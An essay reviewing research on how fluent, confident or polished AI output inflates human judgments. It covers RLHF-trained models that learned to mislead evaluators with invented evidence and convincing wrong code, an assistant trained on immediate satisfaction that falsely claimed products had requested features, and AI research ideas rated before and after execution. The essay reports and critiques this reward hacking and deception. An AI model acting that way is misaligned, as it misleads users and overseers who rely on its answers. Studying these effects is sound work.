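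Length and expressions of certainty affect how lay readers judge AI answers. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers and colleagues ran experiments with 301 participants in the United States (UC Irvine, 2025). Each participant saw a language model's answers to 40 exam-style questions and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. When the answers came with the model's ordinary explanations, participants consistently overestimated its accuracy.

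The researchers then varied the length of the model's explanations and worded them as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the answer. Participants trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The wording also strongly affected how confident participants were in the answers.

Length was therefore a misleading cue, but the certainty wording helped participants get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers had matched it to the model's internal confidence in each answer. A confident tone misleads readers when it doesn't reflect actual confidence in what is being claimed, as in a paper that describes every result with the same certainty.

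*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports an experiment in which people who made decisions with AI advice felt more confident in those decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The kind of explanation they saw, or whether they saw one, made no detectable difference to their confidence.

Whether readers accept wrong answers matters more than confidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this by asking 80 online workers to each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims were based on Wikipedia, and other people had written them to be hard to check. One group of workers saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw either a short ChatGPT explanation with its verdict, relevant Wikipedia passages, both of these, or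 a pair of explanations arguing for and against the claim.

The explanations helped overall. Workers who read them were right 74% of the time, against 59% for those who saw only the claim. Workers who read the passages were about as accurate, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for those who read the explanations.

This average hides what happened when ChatGPT was wrong. The table splits the workers' accuracy by whether its verdict was right:

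| What the workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Workers who read a wrong explanation sided with it 65% of the time, which is the false pass rate. People who saw only the claim gave the same wrong answer 51% of the time, so the wrong explanations made workers less accurate than if they had guessed. Showing both sides removed this harm, but also much of the benefit of the right explanations.

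This experiment didn't hold the content fixed, since a wrong explanation contains false statements as well as fluent prose. It shows how much readers trust the two together. The model was also GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and when workers caught its mistakes, the most common reason was that an explanation contradicted itself. Newer models contradict themselves less, so readers get that clue less often. Their verdicts are also right more often, and only an experiment with current models could show the net effect of the two changes.

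Ratings can even favour the less truthful text. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. People rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory, and came away trusting AI more. The arguments differed in content, so the preference can't be attributed to polish. But the result shows that people may call an answer informative without a good way of knowing whether it is true.

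### Credit for clarity and credit for soundness

Feld and colleagues consider writing an important part of a paper's quality because clear writing helps other people understand the ideas, so they don't regard their result as evidence of a bias that reviewers should get rid of. They cite an experiment by Freeling and colleagues (2021) in which undergraduates understood scientific abstracts better, and felt more confident in their understanding, after someone had improved the writing. If clearer writing helps a reviewer understand a good result, the reviewer should rate it higher.

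A reviewer who knew everything about a sound, easy-to-follow paper would still give it credit for clarity, so that credit isn't rating inflation.

Clearer writing can still distort an estimate of speedup. Suppose an AI tool only rewrites sound papers more clearly. If the economists' stated chances of acceptance are accurate, a conference would accept about 14% more of these papers (67% instead of 59%). Counting acceptances would then give a speedup of 1.14, even though the researchers had produced no more sound research than before. Clearer papers are worth having, but studies should count improvements in clarity separately from additional research.

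Few of the experiments directly tested whether polish also makes research seem more correct. Feld and colleagues asked about overall quality and the chances of acceptance and publication, so their 0.4-point gain could reflect clarity, apparent soundness or both. Armstrong asked about the competence of the research, which is closer to soundness, and simpler writing lowered that score. Eriksson asked about the quality of the research. Because his equation can't have made anything clearer, his experiment is the best evidence here that readers with research training give undeserved credit for presentation. Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be correct. Extra length raised that judgement without improving the answers, but their participants were not experts and were not judging research.

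An experiment could test whether reviewers reward clear writing for its own sake or take it as a sign of good research, by editing both sound papers and papers with known errors. Clear writing ought to make mistakes easier to find, so if reviewers reward only clarity, editing should help the sound papers more and might even lower the ratings of the flawed ones. If editing raises both sets of ratings by the same amount, and reviewers miss as many errors as before, they are probably treating good prose as a sign of good research. Feld and colleagues can't distinguish these cases because they didn't know which of their papers had serious errors.

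### Expertise and review time

Expertise seems to help when it covers the specific flaw. The game theorists were not fooled by Dr. Fox, and readers with mathematical training ignored the equation. Eriksson also describes an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. Non-experts found the explanations more satisfying with the neuroscience, while neuroscientists found them equally or less satisfying.

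General experience in a field is less protective. Feld and colleagues matched papers to economists by specialty, and the economists still preferred the edited versions. This is a worry for alignment research, where a reviewer may know the literature well but have no special knowledge of the step that fails. For example, someone reviewing a paper on an AI model's "deception feature" may know a great deal about interpretability but not know which phrases activate that feature.

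Motivation may matter too. Strømsø describes a reanalysis of the Dr. Fox experiments in which researchers had promised some students money for correct test answers. Only the lecture's content affected those students' ratings and scores, while the lecturer's enthusiasm affected both for students who had not been promised money. Reviewers who have to rely on a result in their own work might likewise pay more attention to its substance than reviewers who only have to fill in a form.

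More time should also help, but none of these experiments varied how much time readers had. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper. Feld and colleagues note that this resembles how people choose papers for conferences or decide which ones to read carefully. A full review is much more thorough, so their estimate may not apply to one.

The fact-checking experiment hints that extra time isn't enough. Workers who had both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, almost three times as long as those with the explanation alone. When ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for the explanation-only group, a difference that chance could explain. Workers with the passages alone took about as long as those with both and reached 54%. With only 16 people in each group, this result is weak, but it fits the idea that a wrong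 explanation can influence readers even when they have the evidence. A reviewer might therefore do better to look at the data before reading the paper's account of it.

### When readers know that AI wrote the text

Some readers may instead mark work down when they learn that AI helped write it. Majumder and Lee (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested how labelling the source of a scientific abstract changes the way experts treat it. They gave researchers abstracts in their own field, some written by people and some by AI, and rewarded them for editing each one to a standard fit for peer review. Only some participants knew where the abstracts came from.

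When abstracts weren't labeled by source, participants made fewer changes to the AI abstracts than to the human ones, often because the AI abstracts seemed more readable. Errors could survive this way, since people who see less to fix may also check less. Across the experiment, participants' beliefs about who had written an abstract explained much of their editing better than its objective quality did. When participants knew the source, careful stylistic edits made an abstract more likely to be accepted, especially if AI had written it.

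A label can change how experts handle the same text. But Majumder and Lee measured edits and acceptance, not how many points a reviewer would take off a research paper for an AI label. There is less evidence for that kind of penalty than for a reward for polish.

A lower rating for work labelled as AI-assisted isn't necessarily a bias, since such work may contain more hidden errors. The penalty is unfair only if it exceeds what the difference in error rates justifies.

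Marking down papers labeled as AI-assisted wouldn't undo the effects of polish, even if the penalty were the right size on average. Suppose polish adds half a point to every AI-assisted paper's rating and the label takes half a point off. The average rating is then correct, but reviewers are no better at telling wrong papers from sound ones, because both lose the same half point. The penalty also applies only to researchers who disclose their use of AI. Those who don't disclose it keep the extra half point, which gives everyone a reason not to disclose.

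Hiding the labels removes the penalty only if reviewers can't recognise AI prose. To address this, the researchers who compared AI and human research ideas had a language model rewrite all the proposals in one style. This can make wording and format similar, but it doesn't remove a plausible argument for an idea that doesn't work.

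## Experiments on models trained for human approval

Training a model for human approval can change which mistakes it makes, as well as how its work reads. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this effect most. The best-known test of it is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained small models on rewards that imitate human approval, and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after training. Three other researchers later reran part of the training and found serious faults in it.

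### Correctness, human rating and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three scores for an answer: correctness, which is what developers want; the human rating, which one person gives in limited time; and the training reward, an automatic score that stands in for the human rating. Only the training reward shapes the model. If it misses the same errors that people miss, a model that learns to exploit it may also mislead people, even though no person judged its answers during training.

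The researchers measured this on two tasks whose answers could be checked. One was QuALITY, a set of reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, the model was given the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had to choose one and argue for it. The other was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests.

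The experiments on reading questions tested two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers and arguments for this type of question. The other was more general and was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.

There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers first watched how programmers check code. The programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. In training, the researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. The correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

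### Approval rose and correctness hardly did

Thirty-five readers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, judged the answers to the reading questions. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none of them judged the same question twice.

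The researchers started with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly or were careless in practice rounds, including readers who blindly agreed with the model. The people who remained were probably harder to fool than the original pool.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False pass rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
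| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so a developer who looked only at approval would have mistaken higher approval for better answers. The false pass rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, which keeps the comparison fair. Overall approval rose by less because it also includes correct answers.

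An error rate of 58.5% is striking, because the readers were choosing between two options. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

Between 71% and 76% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. With so few programmers, though, their result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The readers used their full three minutes before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the result either.

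As a control, the researchers also trained the models on correctness itself and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness went up, and the false pass rate rose far less than it had with the approval-like rewards. The readers often marked these answers "unsure" because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations. So reinforcement learning alone doesn't make wrong answers convincing. Whether it does depends heavily on what the reward can detect.

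### How the wrong answers got through

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was often irrelevant or made no sense. One question was what would follow if money moved to open-access journals. The untrained model gave a vague general argument for the wrong answer. The trained model supported the same answer with apparent quotations, named economists and sums in billions of dollars, and the reader cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

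The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which readers noticed. After training, it usually supported the same answer throughout, and its mistakes were more often hidden in a plausible chain of causes.

Wrong programs from the trained model often misled evaluators by passing all of the three to five tests that each one wrote, even though those tests were not used in training. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator could find its bug because the code had a tidy structure.

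The false pass rate rose by 18 points even though training made the programs harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so polish can't account for the increase. The trained model also made fewer of the boundary errors that programmers look for first. Training seems to have removed the errors that a quick look would catch and left the rest, as the earlier check does in the selection argument.

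The researchers tried a detector that looks inside the model. This kind of detector had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but on these programs it did little better than guessing.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR 2026 blog track. When they reran the reading experiment with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This led them to check what text the models had been given.

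They found two faults. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but couldn't check the answers. The model in training did receive the story, but the code cut it off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. Training could therefore improve little except the model's persuasiveness.

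They then fixed these faults for the general reward. They gave both models the full text of the story, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 can't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a fall from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. The reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the task, disappeared.

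Chandna and colleagues say that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking, but one of their runs contradicts this. In that run they kept the new model and the new instructions but restored the old cuts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so by their definition there was no reward hacking even with both faults present. Something else they had changed must have stopped the fall. Their definition is also narrow, because it excludes this run even though the reward rose while accuracy hardly moved, which is the pattern that originally worried Wen and colleagues. The comparison still shows that access to the story greatly affects whether the model learns to be right.

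The critique has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It repaired only one of the three setups, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. More importantly, it didn't repeat the human study, so the repaired model's false pass rate is unknown. That model would still get 28% of the questions wrong, and those wrong answers might be more or less convincing than before.

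The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the reward came from running the programs on real tests, so it partly reflected correctness. Even the critics would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect. The result's weaknesses are that the sample had only ten students and that the reward was a simple rule instead of one learned from human preferences.

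### The reply, and what is left

The original team replied that the experiment was meant to study flawed supervision. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article either, and because earlier studies had also kept the text from their judges. They added that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software and among companies with less computing power than the leading labs. They stressed that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

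That last point is fair, but the defence of the missing story is weaker. The 35 readers in the team's own study had the story, so the reward model imitated a judge with less information than the real ones. The judges in the earlier studies had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The paper also said that it studied a standard training process. Chandna and colleagues complain that it never mentions the missing story. This is slightly unfair, because a table in the appendix lists what the reward model received, and the story isn't on the list. But few readers would have worked out from the table that the reward model was judging without the story.

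All of these faults concern how the model came to write its answers, not whether the answers misled people. Readers who had the passage, three minutes and a reason to get it right accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, up from well under half. The experiment can't establish how often ordinary training produces answers like these, and the faults may account for much of the increase. Chandna and colleagues still think that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that products trained on users' feedback have already shown it.

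A judge that can't see the facts is more realistic in alignment research than in a reading test. The reviewer of the invented "deception feature" paper was in much the same position, because nobody had run the experiment that would have shown that the label was wrong. The comparison is limited because an AI research tool can often run the missing experiment, whereas the reading model could not get the rest of the story.

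### Models that had the facts

A later paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate the two faults. The researchers trained a shopping assistant that had complete product information, while its customers couldn't see the features they were asking about. One version learned from customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and the other from their satisfaction after a simulated outcome, such as finding out that the new television lacked the required resolution. A larger language model played the customer during training, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

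| Average result | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on satisfaction after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This comes close to measuring rating inflation directly, because the same people rated the same service before and after they learned what was wrong with it. Ratings were inflated by about 1.1 points for the first assistant and not at all for the second. The immediate ratings did not show that one assistant was much worse than the other.

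*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what such assistants claimed. When told that a product lacked the requested feature, a model still claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training for immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts but hadn't become much more confused about them.

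So a model can learn this behaviour even when it has the relevant information. It may be enough that the judge can't check the answer when rating it. However, these were again small models with narrow training, and the human study had no untrained model for comparison.

### Newer models

Effects are weaker in studies of ordinary output from newer models. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. The false pass rate works out at 53% for the answer alone, 58% with an explanation in its favour and 47% with arguments on both sides. Each group had only 25 people, so these gaps could be due to chance. The favourable explanation also raised acceptance of right answers, from 61% to 75%.

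More persuasive wording doesn't necessarily do more damage. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course, with help from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and people's accuracy didn't change significantly. But prompting a model to be persuasive is a much cruder method than training, which can reinforce whatever wording proves effective.

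In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed politics with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. In some conversations, a reward model trained on earlier conversations picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With open models, this moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With commercial models, the gain in persuasion was about 0.6 points.

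The difference was larger between two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart. The newer one moved opinions 3.5 points more, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The false claims probably weren't what made it more persuasive, since telling another model to make things up didn't make that model more persuasive. People were persuaded mostly by the number of factual claims. Ordinary commercial training can therefore make a model both more persuasive and less accurate, at least when someone asks it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, so they couldn't tell whether training for approval was responsible.

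## AI and human research ideas rated before and after execution

The best evidence on how experts rate AI research comes from two studies in which reviewers rated the same ideas before and after execution. Reviewers read a proposal and gave the idea an *ideation score*. Researchers then implemented the idea, tested it and wrote a short paper, and other reviewers gave the finished project an *execution score*. The execution score is still an expert's opinion rather than ground truth, but the reviewers who gave it could see whether the method had worked, while those who read the proposal had to guess.

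Chenglei Si and two colleagues at Stanford ran both stages. All the ideas were prompting methods, which are ways of wording or sequencing instructions so that a language model does better at a task. One researcher can test such a method in a few months without much computing power.

### Which proposals seemed more novel

For the ideation study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving factual accuracy. For every human proposal, an AI system wrote one on the same topic. Seventy-nine of the researchers, including 24 of the writers, reviewed proposals.

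The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. It looked up relevant papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It expanded those into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons judged by the same model. The top-ranked proposals formed one group, and Si picked another by hand from the same pool.

Reviewers didn't know where a proposal came from. They spent about half an hour on each and scored it from 1 to 10. The average scores were:

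| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The model-ranked ideas had no significant lead in expected effectiveness or overall score.

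The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea specifically for the study, and the average time spent on the task was 5.5 hours. The writers ranked their ideas in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the AI system beat experts' middling ideas on novelty, which is still impressive for a model from 2024.

### What the rewriting removed

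Better prose can't explain much of the AI proposals' lead in novelty, because Si and colleagues tried to standardise the writing. The human writers and the AI system worked from the same template and the same sample proposal. A language model then edited the proposals to match the template's wording and format. It could fix things like punctuation, bullet points and informal phrases, but was instructed not to add, remove or change any detail. Si then checked every human proposal to make sure its content was unchanged. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

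After editing, AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and human ones 902. Longer answers can seem more trustworthy, as Steyvers found in experiments with lay readers. But the extra words may also have contained useful detail, so it's hard to know how much of the AI proposals' lead came from length alone.

More importantly, the editing preserved each proposal's argument, including any promise of an ambitious experiment that would be too expensive to run. Such a promise is part of the research plan rather than polish, but it can also inflate a rating.

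Claude had also selected the AI proposals by comparing them with each other, whereas each human writer submitted a single idea. Si and colleagues chose Claude for this because, given one accepted and one rejected conference paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. This process looks like selection for apparent quality, which widens the gap between ratings and actual quality. But the filter was probably weak, because Claude agreed with the human reviewers on the study's proposals only 53.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

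The human reviewers didn't agree with each other much. The researchers split each proposal's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of proposals, and checked how often the other half put a proposal on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% on language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, where reviewers could read about finished experiments. An individual ideation score is therefore weak evidence of an idea's quality. Averaging more than a hundred reviews can still show that reviewers prefer one group of ideas, but not whether that preference is correct.

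### Forty-three ideas carried out

Si and colleagues had researchers carry out ideas from the ideation study. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team randomly gave each of them an idea on one of those topics without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Twenty-four people got an AI idea and 19 got a human one.

The researchers who executed the ideas could change experimental details, such as the datasets or the baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), but they couldn't substantially change the proposed method. Within three months, they submitted their code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews.

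| Measure | AI ideas: ideation → execution | Change | Human ideas: ideation → execution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell further than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference is statistically significant (p between 0.001 and 0.025, after correction for testing several measures). On the overall score, the AI ideas lost 1.35 points more than the human ideas. This figure is imprecise because the sample is small. An estimate worked back from the p-value suggests the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about half a point to a little over two points.

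It is much less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not novelty, when each review was counted as a separate data point. They had no significant lead on any measure when each idea was counted as one data point.

Analyzing the scores by idea is safer because the four or five reviews of each project judge the same results and so aren't independent. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ in their execution scores, but say they lacked the statistical power to confirm it. The AI ideas lost their lead after execution, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were then better.

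If the execution scores are about right, reviewers overrated the AI proposals by about 2 points and the human ones by 0.6. The gap of 1.35 points is then a direct estimate of how much more they overrated the AI proposals, and it could be a starting point for correcting a measured speedup.

Within each group, ideas with higher ideation scores also did not reliably score higher after execution. The correlation between overall ideation and execution scores was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, and neither differs reliably from zero in samples this small. Both scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation, but a team that had funded the highest-rated proposals would have gained little. For example, one human idea was to use several language models to hide dangerous knowledge from users. Reviewers of the proposal gave it 4.0 for expected effectiveness, while reviewers of the finished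 project gave it 7.0.

### Could something else explain the larger fall?

The most serious rival explanation is regression to the mean, in which ideas with lucky ratings tend to score lower when rated again. Nobody chose the ideas by their scores, but by chance the 24 AI ideas had a high average overall ideation score of 5.38, compared with 4.83 for all the model-ranked ideas in the ideation study (counting each idea once). The 19 human ideas averaged 4.60, slightly below the 4.69 for all human ideas.

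If this was pure luck and a second rating had brought each group back to its full average, the AI ideas would have fallen by 0.55 and the human ideas would have risen by 0.09. That accounts for just under half of the 1.35-point difference and leaves about 0.7 points. By the same calculation, luck accounts for 43% of the difference in effectiveness, 34% in excitement and 10% in novelty. If the comparison is instead with the hand-picked AI ideas, which averaged 5.32, luck accounts for only about an eighth of the overall difference. So regression to the mean may have exaggerated the gap, but it probably didn't create most of it.

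Reviewers may also be stricter with finished papers than with proposals. If they took the same number of points off every project, the gap between the AI and human ideas would not change, but they might instead take off the same percentage. The overall score of the human ideas fell by 14%. The same percentage loss would have lowered the score of the AI ideas from 5.38 to 4.65, but it fell to 3.41.

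People spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, which might have hurt the AI ideas' results. But the people with AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score, 3.58 out of 5, and found both groups about equally faithful to the original proposals. The difference in hours may partly be a result of the ideas, since people may stop sooner when a method shows no promise.

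The researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one for six of the AI proposals and none of the human ones. Without those six, the AI ideas lost 2.01 points overall instead of 1.98, and the gap stays significant on all four measures.

Bias from dropouts is harder to rule out. Sixty-six people started and 43 finished. Si and colleagues attribute one departure to an idea that was too vague to carry out and the rest to personal reasons. If some people in fact left because their idea wasn't working, the finished projects make the ideas in their group look better than they were.

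### What reviewers of the proposals took for granted

Reviewers often scored a proposal on the assumption that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea for reducing social bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might well fail and leave nothing to publish. Reviewers had to give a single number, so they couldn't make the score conditional on success. After execution, the project's overall score averaged 4.0.

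An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" received credit for evidence that didn't exist yet. The plan was for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the model's outputs. One reviewer thought this analysis could be a major contribution, and Si and colleagues name it as one of the main reasons for the idea's high excitement scores. The proposal also relied on two datasets that turned out to lack the social information the experiments needed.

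The researcher who carried out the idea removed both datasets and, to save time and money, had a language model judge the outputs instead of people. The evaluation plan had impressed readers of the proposal most, but a reviewer of the finished paper objected that without human raters it was hard to tell whether the outputs had become more culturally appropriate or the model was responding to some quirk of the data.

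Most AI ideas lost points for simpler reasons, such as poor results and weak experiments. Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject and found that nearly all reviewers of finished projects discussed the results. One method, for example, hardly beat a simple prompt that asked the model to show empathy. These reviewers also paid far more attention to the experiments than readers of the proposals had, and they complained about weak baselines, metrics that differed from those in earlier work, and the cost of running a method.

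In the ideation study by Si and colleagues, common complaints about AI ideas included missing baselines, misused datasets and unrealistic assumptions. Their claim that readers of the proposals almost entirely overlooked such problems therefore seems a little too strong. But noticing the problems may not have lowered reviewers' scores much. In that study, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

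This also suggests why the human ideas held up better. Reviewers described them as closer to existing work and to methods already known to be useful. One reviewer said a human idea wouldn't be groundbreaking but would probably work. A modest proposal like that relies on fewer assumptions that an experiment could disprove.

### Ideas that were less new than they looked

The fall in novelty scores needs a different explanation, since running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original. Disappointing results may have led reviewers to give lower scores on every measure, which would fit the correlation of 0.81 across projects between the change in novelty score and the change in overall score. Some ideas may also have been less novel than they first seemed.

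Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written research was plagiarised and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from the Stanford system, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers by another system, The AI Scientist. In 24% of the documents, the experts found that the method matched earlier work one-to-one or borrowed heavily from it without credit, and the original authors confirmed this. Counting cases where the original authors couldn't be reached raises the figure to 36%.

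One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how sure a language model is of its answers. Reviewers in the ideation study had given it an average overall score of 6. Gupta and Pruthi found that each step of its method corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper. For example, the proposal's "resonance graph" corresponded to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix".

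The ideation study's reviewers could search for related work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers. But a source is difficult to find when the copy uses different terminology. Language models detected the copying about 89% of the time when Gupta and Pruthi gave them a deliberately plagiarised proposal together with its source, but succeeded in 51% to 69% of cases when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, detected none of the 36 plagiarised proposals they gave it.

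Gupta and Pruthi didn't have anyone search human proposals in the same way, so their result can't show that AI proposals contain more borrowed work than human ones. Experts who have been told to expect plagiarism may also see too much of it, and in four cases the original authors lowered the experts' similarity score by two points or more. Still, the study gives a reason to discount the AI lead in novelty. It gives less reason to doubt that the ideas work, since a copied method may work well.

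Repetition is another problem that a reviewer can't see in a single proposal. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the method they used.

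Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, started from the claim that existing lines of work were disconnected, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of AI ideas and 5% of human ones. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that others had confused. Extended reasoning made the AI ideas even more alike in the two models that Chen and colleagues tested with it.

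The human ideas in this comparison came from published papers, so they had already held up in experiments and passed peer review, while the AI ideas were first attempts. This may explain some of the difference, but it is less likely to explain why ideas from two unrelated models resembled each other more than either resembled the human idea from the same sources.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords that marked the following year's research frontier, while human papers that built on the same earlier work covered 36.5%. This is consistent with AI searching more narrowly, though keyword coverage doesn't measure whether ideas are correct.

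Reviewers score ideas one at a time, so their scores can overstate progress when the ideas are similar. Ten proposals that combine familiar methods in much the same way may each deserve a decent novelty score but together contribute much less than ten distinct ideas.

### Newer models

The fall in ratings may be quite different in size today, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old and nobody seems to have repeated the execution study with newer models. The study covered only prompting methods, which researchers can test on standard benchmarks. Six of the 43 projects were about safety, mainly making models harder to attack, and none resembled the conceptual work for which no experiment exists.

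*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. This benchmark compares more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature up to the end of 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

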